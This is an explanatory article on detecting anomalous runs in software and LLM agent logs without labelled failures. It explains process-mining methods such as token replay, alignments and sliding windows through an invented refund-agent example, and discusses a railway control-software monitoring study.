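# Detecting anomalous behaviour in the logs of software agents without labelled failures

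## What an agent's log records, and what it means to have no labelled failures

Anomaly detection is the search for records that do not fit an expected pattern. For software agents, the records are logs of what an agent did, and the aim is to find the runs that went wrong. An agent here is any program that carries out a task as a series of steps. Some agents, such as railway controllers, follow a fixed design. Others use a large language model (LLM) to choose each step as they run, and act by calling tools such as a database search or a payment service. Operators usually have many logs but hardly any runs that somebody has examined and marked as failures. Many of the methods for working without these labels come from process mining, a family of techniques for analysing event data that was developed around business processes. Researchers now apply these methods to LLM agents too.

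### Events, traces and variants

The smallest unit of a log is the event. *Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs* (2021) lists the usual minimum contents of an event as a case identifier, an activity name and a timestamp. For an agent, the case is a run, which is one execution of the agent on one task. An activity is a kind of step, such as "issue refund", and an event is one occurrence of it, such as the refund issued to a particular customer at 14:02. A run's events, in time order, make up its trace, which papers on LLM agents more often call a "trajectory". Two runs with the same activities in the same order belong to the same variant, even if their timestamps or customers differ.

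The event log is the collection of all the traces, including repeats. *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (Vitale, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a multiset, a set that can hold the same member several times. The repeats matter later because several methods depend on how often a variant occurs.

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a real log from a simulated coffee shop run by LLM agents. A customer asks for an espresso, and four events with the same run identifier follow within a second.

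| Time | Event type | Some of the recorded details |
|---|---|---|
| 09:28:38.479 | prompt | "Can I please have an espresso for Max" |
| 09:28:38.482 | agent_start | Order Agent |
| 09:28:38.483 | call_llm | model GPT-4.1; 372 tokens in, 27 out; 691 ms |
| 09:28:39.178 | execute_tool | process_order, with the order and customer as arguments; 3.7 s |

A method that looks only at sequences keeps the names and throws the right-hand column away.

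The terms in this section are illustrated with an invented log, small enough to score by hand, from an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent can read the customer's message (read), look up the order (lookup), check the refund policy (policy), refund the payment (refund) and reply to the customer (reply). The log contains ten runs, and two more have just arrived.

| | Sequence of activities | Runs |
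|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | read, lookup, policy, refund, reply | 6 |
| Variant 2 | read, lookup, policy, reply | 3 |
| Variant 3 | read, policy, lookup, refund, reply | 1 |
| Run U | read, policy, lookup, reply | new |
| Run F | read, lookup, refund, reply | new |

In variant 2, the policy rules out the refund, so the agent declines. Variant 3 is unusual but harmless, since the agent still consults the policy before it pays. In run U, the agent consults the policy, then the order, and declines a refund. This is a legitimate unseen sequence, meaning that it is acceptable but absent from the data that defined normal behaviour. In run F, the agent pays without consulting the policy. The operator wants an alarm for F but not for U. The crudest detector, which raises an alarm for any sequence not on a list of known variants, raises one for both.

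### How raw messages become activity names

The raw log of an LLM agent contains messages, function calls with arguments, shell commands and error text. Somebody has to decide which of these count as the same activity and give it a name, such as "lookup". *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, describes such records as semi-structured. The logging software fixes the event types, the model identifiers and the links between a step and its sub-steps, while the user's question and the model's answer are free text.

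Fixed rules can name the activities in a log. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) apply such rules in order of priority. If a message carries a tool call, the function's name becomes the activity. Otherwise, the name comes from an action tag in the text, then from a command in a code block, and if neither is present, from the sender's role and the type of content. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, they grouped raw commands into categories such as search, edit and execute, and ended up with 24 activity names. *ATLAS* (2026) instead uses an LLM to propose categories for the raw commands and tool calls, and later to merge labels that mean the same thing. This avoids writing rules for each new tool, but the description of normal behaviour then depends on the labels that a second model chose.

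The level of detail in activity names can determine whether a fault is visible. Suppose the refund log gave every tool call the single name "tool". Lookup, policy and refund are all tool calls, so variant 2 and run F would both become (read, tool, tool, reply), and the fault would no longer be visible. If the names included the order number, every run would be its own variant, with nothing to compare it to. The format that Vu and colleagues propose stores both a technical event type and a readable activity name, so the analyst can choose between them.

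Wang and colleagues point out that even in a common format, records from different sources can share a structural type but represent different actions. They also found that agent logs usually include inputs, outputs and timing, but less often include the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Sometimes the operator cannot access that information. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the tool calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record all of these without access to the prompts.

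### How a run can go wrong

Vitale and colleagues name skipped, wrongly ordered and unknown activities as three kinds of anomaly in a sequence. Run F skips the policy check. A run (read, lookup, refund, policy, reply) would have the right activities in the wrong order, because the agent would check the policy after issuing the refund. Closing the customer's account would be an unknown activity, because it appears in none of the ten logged runs.

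A run can also fail with a normal sequence. The refund agent may follow variant 1 exactly and still pay 500 euros where it owed 50, or misread the policy it consulted. Böhmer and Rinderle-Ma (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Business Process Runtime Behavior*, give a similar example of a payment process, where a simple threshold on the amount would be enough to raise an alarm. They also describe collective anomalies, in which each run looks unsuspicious and only the set of them does harm. Twenty small refunds to one customer would be an example. A run that misses its goal without a crash or an error message, as many of these do, is called a silent failure.

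There is little evidence on how many failures are visible in the sequence of tool calls. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated tools (1,140 runs) and scored every run against a rubric. The study also measured how similar the ten tool sequences were for each model and task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Agreement in the arguments of the tool calls was not significantly correlated with correctness (correlation 0.12).

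This is weaker support for monitoring tool sequences alone than it appears. The rubric marks a run as wrong if it leaves out a required tool, which builds in part of the link between tool sequences and failure. And about one run in ten failed even in the steadier group, where the tool sequences were nearly alike.

### Four substitutes for failure labels

A label marks a run as good or faulty, and recorded traces do not come with labels. Böhmer and Rinderle-Ma, who reviewed 35 papers from 2005 to 2016, say labels are scarce because experts have to do the labelling, which is expensive, and because anomalies are rare, so even a labelled collection contains few of them. Most of the work they reviewed did not use labelled failures. Such methods need a substitute for the labels, and every candidate still requires some human knowledge.

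The option that takes the least work is to use the whole log and assume that faults are rare, so that common behaviour is probably fine and rare behaviour is suspect. Nobody has to inspect any runs, but somebody has to know that faults are rare, and Böhmer and Rinderle-Ma warn that detection gets much worse when they are not. If the refund agent had skipped the policy check in six runs out of ten, skipping it would count as normal. Smaller numbers of undetected faulty runs, known as contamination, can also distort what a method learns. Rare behaviour can also be harmless, as with variant 3, the rarest variant in the refund log.

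An operator can instead collect a reference set of runs believed to be good and flag any run that differs greatly from them. This is called one-class detection. Someone has to check that the reference runs are good, and silent failures make this harder, because a run that ended without an error message may still have paid the wrong customer. The set also has to be varied enough. If an operator checked only the six runs of variant 1, the reference set would contain no failures, but the detector would flag every run in which the agent rightly turned down a customer.

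A third possibility is to write down in advance what the agent should do. For example, all ten logged runs and U satisfy the rule "no refund before the policy check", while F violates it. The reference can also be a process model, which explicitly describes the sequences a process allows. Comparing traces with such a model is called conformance checking. Both approaches require somebody to understand the process, put it into a checkable form and keep it up to date, and the check flags only behaviour that person thought to forbid or forgot to allow. A railway controller has a design to work from, but an LLM agent may have only a prompt, and Vu and colleagues argue that prompts increasingly serve as the de facto definition of the process.

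Finally, one can create the missing failures by altering good runs, for example by deleting an event, swapping two, or inserting a foreign one. A detector can then be trained or tested on both kinds. The person who designs the alterations has to know that they produce faults, ideally ones like those that occur in practice. In the refund log, deleting the policy check from variant 1 gives run F, a true fault, but swapping the lookup and the policy check in variant 2 gives run U, which is fine. If the generator labels both as faults, the detector will learn to reject U. Cho and colleagues use shuffled copies of real traces as invalid sequences when they test their automata. This is a reasonable check that order matters at all, but some shuffled runs may be valid.

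### Why legitimate unseen sequences are unavoidable

*Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (2021) describes a log as a sample, made up of the traces that the system generated and recorded over some period, out of all those it could have generated. The refund agent chooses which source to consult first and whether to pay. With two options for each choice, there are four variants. The log contains three of them, and U is the fourth. The agent consulted the policy first in one run out of ten and declined in three out of ten, so if the two choices are independent, it should do both in about 3% of runs. The chance that a log of ten runs contains no such run is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. With ten yes-or-no choices instead of two, there would be 1,024 variants, and most logs would miss most of them.

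LLM agents make this worse because their behaviour varies even when the task stays the same. In Yagubyan's experiment, ten runs of the same task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model. Vu and colleagues consider this variability intrinsic to LLM agents, which can legitimately take different paths through similar cases.

The Good-Turing estimate, which bears the names of Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, puts a number on what the log is missing. Count the variants that occur exactly once, f₁, and divide by the number of runs, n. The result is the approximate chance that the next run is a new variant:

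P(new variant) ≈ f₁ / n = 1/10

If we remove each of the ten runs in turn, the other nine contain the same variant in every case except the single run of variant 3, so one run in ten would have shown a variant not seen in the others. If runs are independent and variant i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals the expected chance of a new variant after n − 1 runs. Related estimates have long been used outside software. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021), for example, cites a paper on how many words Shakespeare knew.

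Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, use a refined version to decide how much of a stream of events an analysis needs. Their formula for coverage, the probability that the variants seen so far account for the next run, also uses f₂, the number of variants that occur exactly twice:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (1 − 2f₂ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂))

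With f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0 and n = 10 it gives 0.9, which agrees with the simpler estimate. Imenkamp and colleagues also estimate the total number of variants. For the refund log that formula gives 3, the number already seen, but run U shows that this is too low. They describe the figure as a lower bound, and they warn that a small sample may contain no variant seen only once, and the estimate would then show complete coverage. With only ten runs, 1/10 is a rough guide at best. The estimate also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, but an update to the model or the prompt can change them. It gives the chance of any new variant, so it can't distinguish U from F, which are both new.

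More data makes new variants rarer, but it cannot by itself determine the boundary of acceptable behaviour. The reason is a result that E. Mark Gold published in 1967, which Cho and colleagues apply to agent traces. In formal language theory, a language is a set of sequences, such as all the acceptable activity sequences for an agent. A learner sees one member after another and revises its guess about the language each time. It identifies the language if its guesses eventually settle on the right one. Gold showed that members alone, or positive examples, are not enough for this in general, including for the class of languages that finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of states) can describe.

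Suppose the refund agent may repeat a lookup, and the log has runs with one, two and three lookups. Any number may be acceptable, or three may be the limit. If the limit is three, a learner that guesses "any number" will never see a good run that contradicts it, and if there is no limit, a learner that always guesses the highest number so far will never reach the right answer. An example of an unacceptable run would help settle the question, as would a decision in advance to consider only a narrower class of languages. Every method that learns from good runs alone makes such a decision, whether or not its designers state it.

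In agent logs, the positive examples that Cho and colleagues work with include failed runs as well as successful ones, because the agent produced both. A model trained on these examples describes what the agent does, which may differ from what it should do.

### Measures of a detector

Once someone has identified the faulty runs, we can measure how well a detector did. The false positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty runs that it flags. Over the two new runs, the list of known variants flags both U and F, so its recall is 1, its precision is 1/2 and its false positive rate is 1, because it flags the only good run. The rule about the policy check has a precision of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. Two runs are too few to show which detector is better. Precision also falls as failures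 get rarer, even if the detector stays the same. Cho and colleagues use "precision" differently, to mean the fraction of invalid sequences that their automaton rejects.

Many detectors produce an anomaly score and let the operator choose the threshold for an alarm. They are usually evaluated by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random faulty run scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two faulty runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. With F and U as the only pair, the AUROC is 1 if F scores higher, 0 if U does, and 0.5 for the list of known variants, which gives both the same score. A high AUROC means the detector ranks runs well,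 but the operator still has to find a threshold that keeps the number of false alarms tolerable.

All of these measures require labels. Researchers who report an AUROC for a detector trained without failures still have labels for the test runs, either from a benchmark that scores each task or from deliberately planted faults. An operator without labels cannot compute these measures on the agent's own log, and has to judge from the published tests whether the detector will behave similarly on that log.

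## Railway control software: checking a log against a designed model

Railway control software has a written design, which an operator can turn into a process model for conformance checking. In process mining the model is usually a Petri net, a diagram with an exact rule for which steps are possible at each moment.

### A Petri net for the refund agent

A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. Arrows lead from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds at least one token. Firing takes one token from each of these places and adds one to each place that the transition has an arrow to. The positions of all the tokens make up the marking, which is the current state of the process. A sequence of activities fits the net if it leads from a given initial marking to a given final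 one.

Suppose the refund agent's designer wants it to read the message, look up the order and check the policy in either order, pay a refund if one is due, and then reply. This net describes the process:

| Transition | Takes one token from each of | Puts one token into each of |
|---|---|---|
| read | ready | lookup due, policy due |
| lookup | lookup due | order known |
| policy | policy due | policy known |
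| refund | order known, policy known | decided |
| (silent) | order known, policy known | decided |
| reply | decided | done |

A run starts with one token in "ready" and should finish with one token in "done". Reading the message produces two tokens, one for each check, and the checks can be completed in either order. A refund requires both tokens, as does the silent transition, which represents the decision not to pay and leaves no event in the log.

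The net accepts exactly four sequences: the three variants in the log and run U. The designer did not need to see a run like U, because the rule that the two checks may come in either order already allows it. However, the net does not represent the policy's terms, so it accepts a refund that the policy forbids.

### Token replay

Token replay takes a trace through the net one event at a time. If a transition cannot fire because a place is empty, the method adds the missing token, counts it and carries on. At the end it counts the tokens left behind. Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption*, give the usual formula for the result:

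fitness = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p)

Here m is the number of missing tokens, c the number consumed, r the number remaining and p the number produced. The first token, in "ready", counts as produced, and the replay finishes by consuming the token in "done".

Run U produces seven tokens and consumes seven, with none missing and none remaining, so its fitness is 1. Run F gets stuck at the refund:

| Step in run F | Consumed | Produced | Missing | Tokens afterwards |
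|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 0 | ready |
| read | 1 | 2 | 0 | lookup due, policy due |
| lookup | 1 | 1 | 0 | order known, policy due |
| refund | 2 | 1 | 1 | decided, policy due |
| reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | done, policy due |
| end | 1 | 0 | 0 | policy due |

The totals are c = p = 6 and m = r = 1, so the fitness is 5/6, or about 0.83. The refund lacked a token from "policy known" and the token in "policy due" never moved, so the counts also show where the problem is.

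The same calculation can be done with vectors. Each transition adds a fixed vector to the marking, and the vector for a refund has −1 for "order known", −1 for "policy known" and +1 for "decided". Just before the refund in run F, "policy known" holds 0 tokens, so adding the vector gives −1, which represents the missing token. Rodríguez-Flores and colleagues use the vector form to let one party keep the trace secret and another keep the model secret. The owner of the trace encrypts each step before sending it, and the owner of the model computes the next marking without decrypting the step.

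An added token can hide later faults. Suppose the agent does every step twice before it replies: read, read, lookup, lookup, policy, policy, refund, refund, reply. Replay adds one token for the second read. The net then holds two full sets of tokens, so the second refund fires as if it were legitimate. Only one token is missing and one remains, out of 12 consumed and 12 produced, so the fitness is 11/12, or about 0.92, which is higher than run F's score even though the agent paid the refund twice.

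This problem is known as token flooding, and there are rules for cleaning up the surplus tokens. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) compares average fitness on five logs with and without the clean-up. Token replay without it scored every log slightly higher than alignments did, for example 0.816 against 0.791 on a log of road traffic fines, but with it four of the five averages matched those from alignments to three decimal places. Flooding therefore makes little difference to the average over a whole log, but it is more of a concern for an operator looking for single faulty runs.

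### Alignments

An alignment finds the sequence in the model that is closest to the trace and lists the edits that separate the two. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, describe three kinds of move. In a synchronous move, the trace and the model take the same step. A model move inserts a step that the model requires and the trace lacks, and a log move deletes a step that the trace contains and the model does not allow at that point. For run F the best alignment has a single model move:

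| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run F | read | lookup | – | refund | reply |
| Model | read | lookup | policy | refund | reply |

If each insertion or deletion costs 1 and silent steps are free, the alignment costs 1. Fitness compares this with the worst case:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost of the worst alignment)

By the usual convention, the worst alignment deletes the whole trace and inserts the shortest run the model allows. Run F has four events and the shortest run also has four (read, lookup, policy, reply), so the worst alignment has 8 deletions and insertions in total, and the fitness is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Token replay gives 5/6 instead because its formula counts different things, so a threshold chosen for one measure does not apply to the other.

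An alignment is computed over the whole trace, so it avoids the surplus tokens that distorted the replay. In the run that paid twice, the best alignment deletes one reading, one lookup, one policy check and one refund. That is 4 edits out of a worst case of 13, for a fitness of 0.69, and the list of edits includes the extra refund.

The explanation with the fewest edits is not always the right one. For example, a run might check the policy too late: read, lookup, refund, policy, reply. Moving the policy check to its proper place takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Deleting the refund takes only one and leaves an ordinary declined request. The alignment therefore reports a refund that should not have happened, although the late check is the likelier fault. Schwanen and van der Aalst point out that edits need not all have the same weight, because some deviations matter much more than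 others. If deleting a refund had a weight of 3 and every other edit a weight of 1, the alignment would report the late check instead. The designer has to choose these weights.

Alignments can be slow to compute because the number of markings the search may have to visit grows very quickly with the size of the net. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for safe and sound workflow nets, the well-behaved class that process mining normally uses. (In a safe net, no place ever holds more than one token.) PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that always solves them quickly. For process trees, which build a process out of nested blocks such as sequences and choices, the problem is NP-complete, which is also hard in the worst case. It can be solved in polynomial time if each activity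 occurs only once in the tree.

The refund process belongs to this easy class, but it would not if the design allowed a second lookup after the refund, because "lookup" would then occur twice in the tree. These results describe the worst case, and short traces are often manageable in practice. Token replay has also had speed problems. According to Rodríguez-Flores and colleagues, the original version had to search exhaustively through the reachable markings, and later work made token replay practical again.

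### A monitor for the start of a train journey

In *Architecting software monitors for control-flow anomaly detection through large language models*, Vitale, Flammini and colleagues (2025) applied alignments to software for the European train control standard, ERTMS/ETCS. A revised journal version with the same title (Vitale, Flammini and colleagues, 2026) uses newer LLMs and has different results.

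The case is the Start of Mission procedure, which a train goes through before a journey. The on-board system validates the driver's identity, connects to a trackside control centre, reports the train's position and obtains a movement authority, which it uses to calculate how the train must brake. The standard describes the procedure mostly in ordinary language, and manufacturers can interpret it differently. The team drew its own simplified diagram of the procedure, converted it to a Petri net, and wrote a Python research prototype that is not in service. A test suite exercised 50 paths through it.

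To be compared with the net, the program has to log its steps under the names that the net uses. An LLM added the log statements to the source code, a step called instrumentation. It received the code, the process model, a prompt and, in the journal version, the tests. The later prompt required the LLM to leave the program's logic unchanged, first list the activity names in the model, and use only names from that list. For example, in the function that handles the driver's identity, Gemini 3.0 Pro inserted separate log statements for entering, re-entering, storing and validating it. The team then ran the tests and aligned the resulting traces with the net.

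The best LLM in the preprint was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a "control-flow coverage" of 84.775%. In the journal version, where each LLM instrumented the code five times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an average of 82.849%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 46.391%. The name of this measure is misleading. Its formula is

coverage = 1 − (number of mismatches) / (total length of the best alignments)

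so it measures how well the logged traces agree with the model, and says little about how much of the model they visit. Ten runs of variant 1 would give the refund agent 100% coverage, even though none of them declines a refund.

Even with the best instrumentation, many good runs did not fit the design. In the preprint, only 37.5% of the traces from the best LLM had a fitness close to 1. The LLMs sometimes omitted or duplicated a log statement. The mismatches from the stronger LLMs also occurred at similar activities, which Vitale and colleagues take as a hint of systematic errors in the program itself. An alignment shows that a trace does not match a model, but the cause can be the software, the logging or the design.

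### From a list of mismatches to an alarm

A rule that flagged every mismatch would have raised an alarm for most of the good runs. The monitor therefore learns which mismatches are usual, with a method that Vitale and colleagues had developed earlier for business processes. Each run becomes a row of numbers, with one column for the mismatches of each activity and a last column for the fitness. For the refund agent the rows would be:

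| | read | lookup | policy | refund | reply | fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Variant 1 with the lookup unlogged | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |

Run F and the run with the unlogged lookup have the same fitness, so no fitness threshold can separate them. If logging often misses lookups in good runs, a detector trained on the separate columns can learn to allow mismatches on lookups and still flag a missing policy check.

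The best detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row to fewer numbers and then reconstructs the row from them. It is trained only on good runs, so it reconstructs familiar patterns of mismatches well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the distance between the original row and the reconstructed one. The team also tried DBSCAN, which groups similar rows into clusters and scores a new row by its distance from them, and used a simple threshold on fitness as a baseline.

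Vitale and colleagues split the good runs into training, validation and test sets. They fitted the autoencoder and the clusters on the training set and chose their thresholds using the validation set. They used faulty runs only for testing, so neither detector used labelled failures. Both depend on the assumption that runs which passed the test suite were good, so this is one-class detection built on a designed model. The paper does not state which runs were used to set the threshold for the fitness baseline.

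The team simulated 50 traces from the model and damaged them in three ways to produce 150 faulty traces: removing activities, swapping activities, and adding activities unknown to the model. Each faulty trace had a random number of edits, three on average. The main results over all 150 are below. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUC is the AUROC as a percentage.

| Autoencoder | Preprint (2025) | Journal (2026) |
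|---|---|---|
| F1 | 96.610% | 95.957% |
| AUC | 93.515% | 93.669% |

The journal's AUC for each kind of fault shows how much the separate columns contribute:

| Fault | Fitness threshold | DBSCAN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing activities | 61.6% | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| Wrong order | 84.8% | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| Unknown activities | 56.2% | 90.8% | 94.6% |
| All three | 67.0% | 89.5% | 93.7% |

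Fitness alone was only slightly better than chance for missing and unknown activities. It did better on swaps, which usually require several edits each.

The F1 score overstates the monitor's practical value because most of the test runs were faulty. The accuracy, precision and recall in the journal version imply that each test contained about 24 good runs and 150 faulty ones. On such a test, a detector that flags every run has an F1 of 92.6%. The same figures imply that the autoencoder flagged 4 or 5 of the 24 good runs, a false positive rate of about 18%. DBSCAN flagged about 18 of them, or three quarters, and still reached an F1 of 94.2%. If 1% of runs were faulty and the autoencoder's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, only about one alarm in 20 would indicate a real fault. The AUC is a better guide here because it does not depend on the share of faulty runs. It suggests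 that the scores separate faulty runs from good ones well, and that a higher threshold might suit an operator who sees few faults.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the good traces came from the instrumented program and carried its logging errors, while the faulty ones came from a simulation of the model and had only the planted errors. A detector could partly be recognising simulated traces, and the experiment cannot rule this out. Unedited simulated traces, labelled as good, would have been a useful control. The number of edits per trace followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of three, so about 5% of the simulated traces should have received none. Unless the team removed these, they counted as faulty although they fitted the model perfectly. Some edits may also have left a trace valid.

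Vitale and colleagues connect their edits to known kinds of programming error, such as a missing condition that makes the program skip a step. A real bug might have further effects, since the program would continue from a wrong state and perhaps take another path. They say the next step is to study faults in real software that ordinary testing misses.

### Checking a run before it ends

Token replay can check a run as it happens, because processing each new event requires only the current marking. In run F, replay detects the missing token at the third event. A monitor placed between the agent and the payment service can stop the refund at that point.

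Tokens left behind are harder to interpret while a run is still in progress. After (read, lookup), run F still has a token in "policy due", but so does any good run that has not yet reached the policy check. An ordinary alignment has the same problem because it would insert the policy check and the reply to complete the run, at a cost of 2, and give a fitness of 0.67 even though the agent had not deviated from the model. A prefix-alignment compares the events so far with the beginnings of runs that the model allows, so the cost here is 0.

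When the refund arrives, the cost rises to 1, and two explanations fit: either the policy check is missing or the refund is superfluous. After the reply, only the missing check still has a cost of 1, because a run without the refund would also need a policy check before the reply, which raises its cost to 2. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm in time and still have to revise its diagnosis. It also cannot determine from the sequence alone that an agent has stopped for good, so it needs a time limit or a signal that the run is over.

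Vitale and colleagues describe their system as a runtime monitor, but they scored complete traces in their experiments. They recommend prefix-alignments for partial or interrupted runs, because ordinary alignments penalise such runs for not reaching the final marking.

### Graded scores

Fitness already replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a number. Burattin (2022), in *Online Soft Conformance Checking*, goes further and gives each step a degree of normality, even a step that has never occurred before. The reference is a table P of how often each activity directly follows each other one, which he takes from a log instead of a design. To leave room for unseen behaviour, he mixes it with a table P′ in which every pair is equally likely:

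S = αP + (1 − α)P′

The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value means more tolerance. The method keeps a running mean of the steps' values in S and divides it by the highest value a step could have. The work per event is constant. A prototype on an ordinary laptop handled about 95 events per second.

Applied to the ten refund runs with α = 0.9, this wrongly rates the faulty run, F, as far more normal than the good run, U. A policy check directly follows the reading in one run out of ten, so that step has the value 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. Run U consists of two such rare steps and one that never occurred (a reply straight after a lookup), and scores 0.09. Run F has two common steps and one rare one, and scores 0.67.

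Building the table of pairs from the design instead of the log does not solve the problem. The two checks may come in either order, so a refund may directly follow a lookup if the policy check came earlier. Every adjacent pair in run F therefore occurs in some legitimate run. The Petri net catches the fault because its tokens record that the policy check has not happened, whereas a table of pairs uses only the previous step. Burattin acknowledges that his model captures only such local behaviour.

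He also compared soft conformance with alignment fitness on 2,500 traces from the tests of a NASA spacecraft program. The correlation was 0.71 with α = 1 and 0.58 with α = 0, when all pairs in the table have the same value, so the learned order of steps accounts for only part of the agreement. The comparison did not measure success at finding faults, which would be stronger evidence than agreement with another conformance score.

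### Runs that the designer did not foresee

Burattin writes that a prescriptive model (a model of what should happen) is "by definition, complete and representative". On this view, a designed model raises no false alarms due to missing data. The net accepts run U without any examples, which supports this view.

The claim holds only if the designer anticipated every acceptable behaviour. Suppose a customer's request does not qualify for a refund, and the order database times out twice. The agent sensibly retries each time, so the trace is read, lookup, lookup, lookup, policy, reply. The net allows only one lookup, so the alignment deletes two, which is 2 edits out of a possible 10 and gives a fitness of 0.8. Run F, which paid without checking the policy, scores higher, at 0.875. Token replay ranks them in the same order, with 0.78 for the retries and 0.83 for run F. Under either measure, any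 fitness threshold that catches the skipped check also flags the harmless retries.

A designer who hears about the false alarm can add a loop to the net, but the new net will also accept an agent that repeats the lookup 500 times. Alternatively, the designer can assign a small penalty to an extra lookup and a large one to a missing policy check, which separates these two runs but does not help with the next unforeseen deviation. A detector trained on mismatches, like the one in the railway monitor, can learn to accept retries if they occur in its good runs, but the operator is then relying on examples again.

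The railway experiment shows how hard it is to obtain a complete model, even for train software. The diagram was one team's simplified reading of an ambiguous standard, the program had more detail than the diagram, and most of the good runs did not fit the diagram closely. This counts against treating every departure from the design as a violation, even a harmless one, although a safety regulator might do so and such strictness is more natural for a train than for a shop. Schwanen and van der Aalst add that deviations sometimes reveal good practices that nobody thought of when designing the process, in which case the model should change.

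A test in the journal version comes closest to measuring this weakness. Vitale and colleagues trained the autoencoder on logs from Claude Sonnet 4.5's instrumentation, then gave it good runs that other LLMs had instrumented. They had told every LLM to leave the program's logic unchanged, so in principle only the logging differed. The AUC fell to 79.17% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, 44.96% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 35.22% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The last two are below chance, so good runs tended to look more anomalous than faulty ones. An operator who changes the logging therefore has to retrain the detector. Vitale and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for good runs with new sequences. The 50 tests produced only about 22 distinct sequences, so many of the good runs in the main test probably repeated a sequence from the training set.

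Vitale and colleagues say that applying their method to another system requires a design that converts to a formal model, access to the source code, a test suite that covers normal behaviour well, and an LLM that can instrument the code. An LLM agent that has only a prompt does not meet the first requirement. Its source code may contain little more than a loop that calls the LLM and executes the tool it picks, so the code has no fixed order of steps to compare with a design.

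## Business process logs: learning normal behaviour from data that contains faults

Many companies have only a log in which an unknown number of runs went wrong, with no design to check runs against and no set of runs that somebody has inspected. A purchasing department, for example, may have years of records of who requested, approved and paid for what, including some orders that nobody should have approved. A detector has to learn what is normal from the same data in which it looks for faults, and most methods for this assume that faults are rare.

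*Analyzing Business Process Anomalies Using Autoencoders* (Nolle, Luettgen and colleagues, 2018) tested eight methods and a random baseline on 700 logs of this kind. The methods included sliding windows that check short stretches of a run, conformance checking against a model discovered from the log, and an autoencoder trained on the traces. Newer detectors exist, but the study is still useful because it varied the share of faulty training runs from 10% to 100%.

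### Sliding windows

Sliding windows come from computer security. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) wanted to detect attacks on Unix programs from their system calls, which are requests to the operating system such as "open" or "read". They expected almost every run of a program to produce a new complete sequence of calls, but the order of calls hardly varied over short stretches. So they recorded the short patterns in normal runs and counted how many patterns in a new run were missing from the record.

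For the mail program sendmail, they built this record from 112 test messages designed to cover its normal variations. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the record had only about 1,500 entries, each a pair of calls and the distance between them. Roughly 5% to 32% of the patterns from other programs did not match the sendmail record. The method also detected several known attacks on sendmail and on the printing program lpr.

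A later version called stide (sequence time-delay embedding) stores whole windows instead of pairs. With windows of length three, the ten runs of the refund agent give this record:

| Window | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| read, lookup, policy | 9 |
| lookup, policy, refund | 6 |
| policy, refund, reply | 6 |
| lookup, policy, reply | 3 |
| read, policy, lookup | 1 |
| policy, lookup, refund | 1 |
| lookup, refund, reply | 1 |

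Runs U and F each have two windows. For run U, which is legitimate, the log contains (read, policy, lookup) but not (policy, lookup, reply). For run F, which skips the policy check, the log contains (lookup, refund, reply) but not (read, lookup, refund). Each run has one unseen window, so the method cannot tell them apart.

Other window lengths do not help. With windows of two, the good run, U, still has one unseen pair and F has none, so U looks worse. With windows of four, each run is a single unseen window. Like Burattin's table of pairs, a short window does not reach back far enough to show whether the agent checked the policy before a refund.

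*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared stide with three alternatives on several Unix programs. All four were one-class detectors, trained on normal traces. A single unseen window could be normal behaviour missing from the training data, so stide counted the mismatches among the last 20 windows and raised an alarm when the count reached a threshold. This worked because the mismatches in real attacks came in clusters, but a refund run with four or five events is too short for clusters to form.

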